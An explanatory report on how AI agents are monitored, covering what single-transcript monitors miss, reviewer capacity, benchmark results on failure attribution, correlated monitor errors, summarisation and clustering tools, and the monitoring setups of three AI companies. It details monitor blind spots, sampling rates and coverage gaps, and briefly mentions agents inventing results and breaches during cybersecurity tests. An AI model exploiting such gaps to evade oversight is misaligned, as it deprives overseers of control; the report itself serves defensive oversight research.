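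Here the comparison takes almost no effort, because a counter on the server would show the overload at once, without an AI model or anyone reading a transcript. The transcripts would probably contain traces of it too, such as requests that timed out. Suppose timeouts appear in 10% of transcripts on an ordinary morning and in 30% during an overload. One transcript with a timeout is weak evidence, but 45 out of 150, compared with the expected 15, are hard to attribute to chance. The matching-bits example is a limiting case because the individual records contain no weak evidence to add up. It proves that some events are invisible to monitors that read one record each, but not that such events are common.

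Comparing records is also harder in practice than in the two-bit example. One day's 10 million runs form about 50 trillion pairs, and a system that checked a thousand pairs a second would need roughly 1,600 years to compare them all. A company therefore has to know which runs belong together, perhaps because they use the same server or file, or work for the same customer. The observer in the example also knows in advance to look for a match. At the company, someone had to realise that total load on the server was worth counting before anyone could install the counter.

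### How many agents one person can supervise

Once a case reaches a person, the limit is time. Researchers on robots have a formula for this, developed to estimate how many robots one operator can control. They call the number fan-out. In the form given by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on uncrewed aircraft, it is

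fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while one works unattended, and adding one counts that robot too.

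Suppose an AI agent can work for an hour before somebody needs to check it, and a check takes ten minutes. One person can then supervise 60/10 + 1 = 7 agents. If the work becomes harder to understand and each check takes 20 minutes, the number falls by three, to four. Another ten minutes per check lowers it by only one, to three, and at an hour per check it is two.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) uses a slightly different version, which divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. Olsen and Wood tested theirs by having people race simulated robots through mazes. In one set of races, people kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, and 5.1 of the robots that could plan a route around obstacles. The calculated effort of dealing with each robot was about the same for both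 kinds, so greater autonomy raised capacity by letting people leave the robots alone for longer.

When Olsen and Wood made the screen smaller, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze, the calculated effort rose by 26% for the planning robots and the average number in use fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The robots were as capable as before, but people found it harder to see what was going on. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats a robot's tolerance for neglect as depending on the interface as well as the robot's autonomy. A tool that brings the relevant parts of a transcript together could increase the number of agents one person can review as much as making the agents more reliable would.

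Interaction time also varies. It includes deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out the problem and giving the command. Olsen and Wood expected choosing and recalling to take longer with more robots, and some of their results fitted that. In the illustration, if each agent that a person supervises adds one minute to every check, the person can manage only five agents, because with five agents each check takes 15 minutes and 60/15 + 1 = 5.

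The basic formula leaves out waiting. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Ten minutes in which nobody notices a problem therefore reduce capacity as much as ten extra minutes of reading. In a simulation where one person supervised four aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning operators lost track of what was happening and did not realise an aircraft needed them. Even in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions, this kind of waiting reduced predicted capacity by 36%. That system most resembles a team that reads only what monitors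 flag.

Both forms of the formula give an upper limit and do not predict how many agents a person will supervise well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same holds for people who check alarms, the 210 working days in the rare-event illustration would need about 300 reviewers. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

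The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent, so that the operator can deal with them one at a time. Agents working on a shared project are often not independent. If a case involves forty transcripts and each takes ten minutes to read, the interaction time is 400 minutes, even before the reviewer has worked out how they fit together. With an hour of neglect time, the formula gives 60/400 + 1 = 1.15, so the reviewer could follow only that one case. Each agent in it could have needed attention several times before the reviewer reached the last transcript.

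## Controlled tests of AI monitors

Researchers can measure what monitors miss by giving them transcripts for which the right answer is already known. If they withhold one piece of information, such as the agent's reasoning or its instructions, the drop in the monitor's score shows how much that information mattered. Most of these tests use one transcript at a time, so they give better evidence about missing context and long records than about events spread over many runs.

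### Monitors that cannot see the reasoning

Suppose a quiz question comes with a note claiming the answer is B, and a model answers B. The model may have worked the answer out or just followed the note. A monitor that reads only the answer can't distinguish these cases, but one that reads the chain of thought may find the model discussing the note.

Guan and colleagues released a public set of tests for how well monitors can follow a model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies these tests to a new model, Beam, and describes two types. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took, such as the intermediate results it used to prove a theorem. In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to detect a property of the behaviour that follows, such as whether the model is making up an answer. Beam's developers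 sampled 30 responses to each prompt with the change and 30 without it.

The score, called g-mean², penalises both misses and false alarms. In its usual form it is

detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Beam's developers used one batch of responses to select the prompts on which the change had an effect and a fresh batch to score the monitor, because using a single batch for both would have favoured prompts on which the change appeared to have an effect only by chance. Beam matched the score of another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the process tests, but this compares two models, not two kinds of monitor.

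*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors of looped models, which pass their computation through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only a model's actions did much worse than monitors that saw its chain of thought or the whole exchange. In several examples from a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the final answer became shorter as the number of loops grew and no longer mentioned the cue in the prompt, although the reasoning before it still connected the cue to the answer. The paper presents these examples as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

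This result probably exaggerates how much a monitor of agents would lose by not reading the chain of thought. The "action" in these examples was a short written answer, which contains little evidence, while an agent's commands usually contain more. Reading the chain of thought should help most when the problem is the model's reason for acting, and the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode does not read it.

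### Monitors without the facts or a rule for using them

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tests what a monitor needs to detect a leak of private data, using 40 constructed requests like the following one. A customer of a shared online service asks for the delivery address in her account, and the service's AI assistant replies with an address. If the address belongs to another customer, the service has leaked private data, but the transcript looks the same as it would if the address were hers.

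Xu drew both customers' values from a pool of four equally plausible ones and assigned them by a fair coin flip. The transcript alone therefore contained no evidence of a leak, as in the earlier example of the matching bits. Nine models acted as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean cases that the monitor passes, on which guessing gives 50%.

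Some monitors also received a second run of the same request, made after Xu changed the other customer's data. If the reply changed too, it must have come from that data. Other monitors received the correct value from the customer's account. Xu gave each kind of information with and without an explicit rule for making the comparison.

| Information given to the monitor | No rule | With the rule |
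|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Transcript and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Transcript and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors that saw only the transcript had to predict the second run to apply the rule. Their predicted value was correct only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. More surprisingly, monitors that had the correct value and only needed to compare it with the reply still averaged 68.2% (first column), and one scored 49%. So a monitor can fail because it lacks a fact or because it doesn't use one it has.

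The monitors also chose "cannot verify" only 12.6% of the time when Xu offered that option on cases that nobody could decide from the transcript. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. A company that received only those verdicts could not tell that the transcripts lacked the information needed to decide.

Real leaks are often easier to see than these, and Xu gives a general limit on what a monitor can achieve from one transcript:

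balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the transcripts of leaking runs differ from those of clean runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce each transcript at the same rate and 1 if they have no transcripts in common. A monitor reaches the limit by flagging every transcript that is more common in leaking runs than in clean ones.

Xu then made the leaks obvious by having the assistant give the wrong type of value, such as a blood group in place of an address. TV was now 1, and a 20-line program detected every leak, but the nine models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right type for the request raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The sentence made no difference when the transcript contained no evidence. A company can easily add such an instruction, provided someone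 knows what the monitor should check.

*The Oversight Gap* is a preprint by one author that uses artificial exchanges and mostly older models. Its remedy also worked unevenly when Xu repeated the test with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user has expressed. Monitors given a second run and a rule scored from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it. A company would have to test such a rule again for each model and each type of problem.

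In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the context in a more realistic setting. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that do web research or repair software, and asked models to identify which component caused each failure and at which step. In one version, the models saw everything. In others, they removed the inputs (the instructions and messages each component received), the background information about the task and the system, or both.

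With the full record, the models named the right component in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Removing the inputs lowered those figures to 56% and 19%, and removing the background as well lowered them to 54% and 17%. A transcript of outputs alone shows the order in which agents acted but not what each agent knew at the time, which matters for failures in which one agent never received a fact it needed. Letting the models rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

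### Long transcripts and several agents

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of this kind. It introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failure cases from 127 multi-agent systems. For each case, a model has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the transcripts and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels.

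Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each transcript in three ways. It was best at naming the agent that made the mistake when given the whole transcript at once (53.5% average accuracy), and best at finding the step where the mistake occurred when reading one step at a time (14.2%). In the third method, GPT-4o repeatedly chose which half of the transcript contained the mistake, and its accuracy fell between that of the other two. All three methods did worse on longer transcripts, and they almost never found the step in transcripts of 93 to 130 steps.

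Newer models clearly score higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The table gives the best score in each category. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| What the model had to find | Random guess | GPT-4o, best of three methods (2025) | Best newer model (2026) |
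|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, short transcripts | 29.1% | 54.3% | 66.7% |
| Agent, long transcripts | 12.0% | 55.2% | 82.1% |
| Step, short transcripts | 19.1% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| Step, long transcripts | 4.2% | 8.8% | 39.3% |

The comparison is not exact. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test of 63 short and 28 long transcripts, only about half of the benchmark. If so, one transcript would change a score for long transcripts by 3.6 points. That is far too little to explain the improvement in finding the step, but the best model still picked the wrong step in about three out of five long transcripts.

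Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of seven small models. On the short transcripts, Qwen 7B found the right step at most 14.3% of the time when asked directly, while a probe found it 47.6% of the time. They conclude that models may register a fault without reporting it. That is possible, but the probes were trained on labelled transcripts and might instead have learned where faults usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in such tests. If most faults come early, a detector can score well by favouring early steps.

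Real transcripts usually contain more than one error. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 148 transcripts of web research and software repair, in which experts had labeled 841 errors. The models had to list the errors and give the type and location of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18.3% of errors in the web research and 5.0% in the software repair. The software transcripts averaged about 617,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and three of the models could not process transcripts of that length.

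Newer models that read a whole TRAIL transcript at once have not beaten the first scores for locating errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.2% of the locations GPT-5.4 gave in the web research transcripts were correct, compared with 54.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. In the software repair transcripts, the figures were 7.0% and 23.8%. GPT-5.4 was better than the older models at naming the types of error present, so it often identified an error's type without finding its location.

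GPT-5.4's location accuracy rose to 82.3% in the web research and 86.0% in the software repair when Madvil and colleagues had it judge each step separately and then assess the run as a whole. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed this system. Their measure counts only the errors that the system reports, so a system that reported one error correctly and overlooked twenty would score 100%. The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it does not mean that the system found more than 80% of the errors.

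One example shows why a monitor needs to judge both individual steps and the whole run. An agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video, failed, and invented them. Both methods caught the invented numbers. Only judging individual steps revealed a malformed command, and only judging the whole run revealed that the agent had searched badly and kept repeating calls that didn't work.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, reading step by step used about 88,000 tokens per long transcript, five times as many as reading the whole transcript once. Searching more extensively can also produce more false reports. In *CodeTracer* (2026), which tests whether models can find the faulty steps in coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4 searched further into the transcripts than GPT-5 and found more of the faulty steps (54.9%). But only 40.5% of the steps it reported were faulty, compared with 45.0% for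 GPT-5.

Mistakes made early in a run seem especially hard to trace. Chen and colleagues tested models on runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. The models identified the decisive step 52% of the time when it came in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it came in the first third. An early mistake, such as giving a job to the wrong specialist, may have no visible effect until a much later step fails.

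### Monitors weaker than the agents they watch

The agents in the short Who&When transcripts ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the newer models that scored well on the transcripts were monitoring much less capable agents. A company monitoring its own most advanced model has no stronger model to use, and may prefer an older one that it trusts more.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models scalable oversight, the use of weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. It gives both players Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results from past wins and losses, and works out how a model's general ability affects its rating as an overseer. The rating levels off when a model is too weak to play at all or already as good as the game allows.

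When the overseen system was 400 points stronger in general ability than its overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. The chances of successful oversight fell further when the overseen system was even stronger. These estimates come from fitted curves and apply to an arrangement in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next.

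The same gap in ability left the overseer with a roughly even chance of winning in Debate but a one-in-ten chance in Backdoor Code, so how a company sets up the monitor's task could matter as much as which model it uses. The opponent in these games is also trying to win, whereas most failures in the other experiments were ordinary mistakes that the agent was not trying to hide. A weaker monitor should have a better chance of catching such mistakes.

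Other experiments suggest that a monitor's ability matters more for some tasks than for others. Xu found no clear relation between the ability of the nine models and how well they detected obvious leaks, though a sample of nine could reveal only a very strong one. All six models that received the correct value and the rule scored 100%. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better than small ones at finding the cause of a failure. A weak monitor may therefore be good enough to compare two values but not to judge which of sixty decisions caused a project to fail.

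### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. To find out whether they share errors, researchers have to test whether the models agree more often than expected from their accuracy alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to questions they both get wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models that err independently and choose among them at random will agree a third of the time. More agreement than that suggests a common cause. The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture.

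The study acknowledges that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two good models may choose the same one without having learned it from the same source. The cause makes little difference for monitoring, because a problem that leads both monitors to the same mistake goes undetected either way. A company that picks the two most accurate models as its monitors may therefore get less protection from the second than their separate scores suggest. In the beta-factor model, the fraction of failures they share would be higher.

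Goel and colleagues use a broader measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It also takes account of agreement on right answers and of the probability that each model assigns to each answer. They studied models acting as judges of other models. In one set of comparisons, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of several dozen other models. The general form of a chance-corrected measure is

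(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 when they always agree.

Monitors usually give a yes-or-no verdict, so the narrower measure, how often two monitors agree when both are wrong, does not work. If both are wrong about a real problem, both have passed it, so they always agree. The useful measure is how often both are wrong. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of real problems. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 4% and both catch 64%, so they agree on 68%. If they instead both miss the same 12% in tests, they both catch 72% and agree on 84%. Their chance-corrected agreement is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and three times as many problems get past both monitors as their separate scores would suggest. A company can calculate these figures from its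 own tests if it records which planted faults each monitor missed, not just how many.

Xu found by accident that two advanced models had made the same error. In an earlier version of the leak test, Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and each model checked all 40 cases and wrongly concluded that nobody could tell a leak from a clean reply. A simple count showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, an imbalance that chance would produce about once in 37,000 tries. Neither model had noticed this, so asking the second one had added only false confidence.

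### Planted faults and unplanned events

Correcting that flaw overturned three of Xu's own findings. One was that monitors holding the correct value scored 90%. They scored 68.2% once they could no longer use the size of the values as a clue. A test with a known answer is useful only if the monitor can't reach that answer by a shortcut, and shortcuts are common. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines several benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, in which researchers insert an error at one step of a run. In each benchmark, a method that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1, so a good score doesn't prove that a monitor understood how the events were connected.

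The answer keys can also be disputed. Madvil and colleagues found that TRAIL's labels blamed the same malformed command on the tool in some steps and on the model that wrote it in others. When one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier rather than the first agent, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. That rule is reasonable, but under a different one, some answers now scored as right would be scored as wrong.

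Planted faults are still the best way to compare two monitors, or to test whether more context helps, because researchers can hold everything else fixed. They can also be used to estimate an upper limit on a monitor's miss rate. If a monitor catches all of 100 planted faults, its true miss rate is probably below 3%, though this limit applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones. A monitor with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all 100.

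Most of these tests are easier than monitoring in real use. Every transcript in Who&When comes from a run that failed, so the model never has to decide whether something went wrong. A company's monitor has to find rare problems among millions of harmless runs, usually without the correct result to check against. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct result, accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 26%.

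The tests are weakest on events that nobody thought to plant. Xu tested monitors on leaks that appeared in a passing remark rather than in the value the customer had requested. Monitors that compared only the requested value detected 99.7% of ordinary leaks but 1.4% of these, so a company that tested only ordinary leaks would have missed the weakness. When Xu told the monitors to look for any difference, they detected 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks but also flagged 75.7% of the clean replies.

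## Methods for seeing patterns across many transcripts

No model can read a large company's millions of transcripts at once, so developers shorten each transcript and then compare the shortened versions. As the example of the matching bits showed, this works only if the shortened versions keep the facts that connect the transcripts.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic built to tell the two uses apart.

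At the lower level, a model summarizes one interaction (a prompt and Claude's response), which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used. At the upper level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing overall. The model breaks the activity down by type, assesses possible harms, cites representative interactions, and assigns a harm category that determines whether a person reads the report. If the reviewer agrees that the report points to a breach of the rules, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

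The click farm can be seen at the upper level because testing a website would not explain hundreds of clicks on advertisements. Conventional classifiers score each interaction against a fixed list of harms, which leaves little information to combine across interactions. Anthropic also told its summarising model to flag plainly harmful uses that the instructions didn't list, which is how the model came to flag attempts to buy explosive precursors.

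Anthropic's staff compared lower-level summaries with the original transcripts, using both staged misuse and real use. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the upper-level reports are harder to test because those reports contain more abstract inferences. They call the reports highly reliable in practice but give no figure. In the review process they describe, staff opened the original transcripts when a report pointed to a breach, so the process was better suited to finding false alarms than problems the reports had left out.

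### How a decisive detail disappears

Suppose a company keeps a backup of its customer database in each of two archives, East and West. Two agents receive separate instructions to cut storage costs.

| Record | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Finds a copy in West at 10:00 and deletes the copy in East at 10:05 | Finds a copy in East at 10:01 and deletes the copy in West at 10:06 |
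| First summary | Deleted a redundant backup after confirming that another copy existed | Deleted a redundant backup after confirming that another copy existed |

A second model then summarises these two summaries along with 298 others: "Routine storage clean-up. Agents confirmed that another copy existed before deleting backups. No concerns." Both agents followed their instructions and checked before deleting, but the company has no backup left.

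Both first summaries are accurate. Someone comparing either one with its transcript would probably also call it complete, because the archive's name hardly matters until the two runs are read together. A completeness score of 98%, measured one interaction at a time, is therefore weak evidence that summaries keep the details that connect interactions.

If the report links to its sources, anyone who suspects a problem can open the two transcripts and find the archive names within minutes. These links make it easy to check a summary's claims. They help less with omissions, because someone who reads "no concerns" has no reason to open the transcripts.

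A more dependable remedy is to stop the model from summarising certain facts at all. If the first summary had to list exactly what each agent deleted and which copy it was relying on, a simple program could find that each agent had relied on the copy the other deleted. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) includes instructions of this kind, which require a summarising model to keep constraints, decisions and file versions, label each fact with its source, and signal when the original wording is needed. However, the paper also has instructions for describing types of work in general terms, and these replace file paths and identifiers with placeholders. In the backup example, both archives would become "storage location" and the difference between them would be lost, although the source labels would remain. As with the counter on the overloaded server, somebody has to know beforehand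 which facts are worth keeping.

### Overviews that seem useful

A person can take in 300 runs in a few minutes by reading a summary, but must rely on a model's judgement of what mattered in each run. They also can't easily tell from the summary whether that judgement was good. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 900 records of an AI model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

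One model summarized each record, reducing it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed each batch of 36 summaries into a single 10,000-token summary, about 1/180 the length of the original records. A stronger model read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how play had changed during training, such as a growing focus on opposing Germany. Three experts rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them, and gave this set an average helpfulness score of 0.90 out of 1.

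Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped AI judges tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. The judges chose first without a hypothesis and then with one. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses significantly improved their accuracy. A different method, which tags short stretches of text and groups related tags, produced 29 hypotheses, of which 26 improved accuracy. It picked up habits that the summaries largely missed, such as the model adopting the persona of Napoleon or correcting itself mid-thought.

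The test disadvantaged the summaries because a 250-token excerpt can't show a strategy that unfolds over a whole game. Even so, the experts' approval did not reliably predict which hypotheses would hold up, so a company should not validate its overviews only by asking reviewers whether they find them useful.

### Grouping conversations by similarity

A report on one user would also miss a click farm that divided its clicks among 300 accounts. Clio, a slightly older Anthropic system, processes a sample of conversations to look for patterns across accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

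A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user requested, and leaves out private details. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups. A model then reads a sample of the answers in each group, writes a title and a short description, and arranges the groups under broader headings. The analyst sees a map or tree that can lead from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones. In ordinary research the analyst never sees a conversation, and Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

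For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts. One group consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor reading them one at a time would have had no reason to flag the misuse. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it.

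Clio also exposed weaknesses in narrower monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where those scores didn't match the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often flagged harmless discussions of how well Dungeons & Dragons characters fight, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

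The only end-to-end tests of Clio used constructed conversations. Claude generated 19,476 of them on 20 known topics, and Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. With 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful or unethical topics, it placed 84% correctly. On real conversations, staff checked the steps separately and found that 96% of 200 summaries were accurate and that about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

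These tests measure how well Clio recognises what a conversation is about, not how often it finds coordinated misuse, so they give no estimate of how many operations like the keyword accounts it misses.

Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In the earlier illustration, 100 of a company's 10 million daily runs contained a serious problem. A random sample of a million runs would include about ten of them, and the algorithm would probably put each one in a large group of similar runs. The two agents that deleted the backups might both be grouped under "Reduce storage costs", an accurate label from which a reader couldn't tell that anything went wrong.

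### Labels that researchers cannot check

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups each use Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

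Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives more detail on what can go wrong. If the model is asked for a problem in every conversation, it will name one each time, however small. Labels also tend to be too negative, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one group.

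The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns against citing them for judgements of an AI system's behaviour, which the original tests didn't validate. The closest test was a rating of how concerning each conversation was, where the model's scores and the staff's had a rank correlation of 0.84. A team monitoring agents mostly needs judgements about behaviour, so it can't assume that Clio's 94% would apply to its own work.

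Keeping the original conversations closed protects users. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues' automated privacy check found private information in about 10% of the raw text and in none of the final group descriptions. The strength of this protection is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical and reports that outside auditors could not identify any user from the data it released.

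### Tracing work between agents

When researchers test an agent themselves, they can usually keep every link to the original record. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reading one long run that may involve many agents. The user supplies the transcript and a list of activities to look for. Ordinary programs extract recorded facts, such as when one agent launched another, and models label what the agent was doing at each step. A reviewer sees this on one timeline and can go from any label to the step it describes.

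Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper, launching helper agents 79 times. The helpers' work accounted for 89% of the run's 13 million tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's output would have missed most of the run. The timeline also showed that only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, a pattern that is hard to notice when reading one step at a time. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling model may have given those outputs other labels, since each output could have only one.

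The labelling model read every output five times and gave the same research-activity label each time for 81.7% of them. This measures how consistent the labels are, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues say that testing the labels' accuracy would require comparing them with an independent source, such as labels from human experts.

They also wrote a program to trace how agents shared work. When an agent opened a file, the program looked for another agent that had written to it earlier. It recorded 922 of these connections across 131 sessions. In one, a helper opened a review of the draft paper after being told to fix five major and four minor problems.

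A similar program that tracked deletions could have preserved the archive names in the backup example, because no model would have had to decide whether the names mattered. But such a program can connect only actions it recognises. The prototype missed some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and direct messages between agents, and the purpose of 558 of the 922 connections was unclear. Even a correctly recorded connection shows only that an agent opened a file, not that it used what it read.

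The demonstration also covered a single run, in which all the agents worked on the same paper. The agents that deleted the backups had separate tasks, so a company would first have to realise that their transcripts were related.

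## Monitoring systems in use at AI companies

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described how they monitor the AI agents they use internally. A company can more easily say how much its monitors read than how much they miss, because, unlike researchers who plant faults in transcripts, it doesn't know in advance where the faults are.

Google DeepMind judges its monitoring by three measures, according to *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). Coverage is the share of traffic that monitors read. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) that they catch. The third is response time. Low coverage is a coverage gap, low recall on traffic that monitors read usually means an understanding gap, and a slow response is a response gap. The paper gives no results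 for these measures.

### What the monitors cover

OpenAI has published the highest figure for coverage. In March 2026 it said that a monitor read 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 29 October, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company was monitoring every evaluation, every environment where the model could use tools, and every run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results). It was also monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

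OpenAI made this change after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, so no one could tell from it whether the evaluations were monitored.

Anthropic described its system in its August 2026 Risk Report, which uses data up to 15 July. Diario TI (2026), comparing the three companies, reports that Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors operate, but that Anthropic does not publish percentages. Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some other traffic. If the sampling is random, each harmful transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected, and it would take about 350 of them for the sample to be more likely than not to include one. The breaches during Anthropic's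 cybersecurity tests were in the traffic that Anthropic only samples.

Anthropic has since extended its delayed monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A company can also check the results of agents' work. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report separately covers monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), security monitoring, and informal monitoring by staff as they use the models. A check on pull requests could catch a harmful change even if no monitor had read the run that produced it, but it would miss an agent that copied data without changing the code.

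A prototype at Google DeepMind has reviewed a million tasks done by coding agents. Without the total number of tasks, this count doesn't show what share of the work the prototype covered. The three companies' figures can't be used to rank the companies because one is a percentage of coding traffic, another is a sampling rate for part of the traffic, and Google DeepMind's is a count of tasks.

### From a cheap check to an investigation

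The system OpenAI described in October has four layers, each using more computing power on fewer cases than the one before. The table combines details from Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it examines | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Monitored traffic, except training runs of the most advanced models and internal Codex use |
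| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools | Traffic the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and all the traffic that skips the probes |
| Investigator agents | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task, with the option of running code to test evidence | Cases the reviewer flags |
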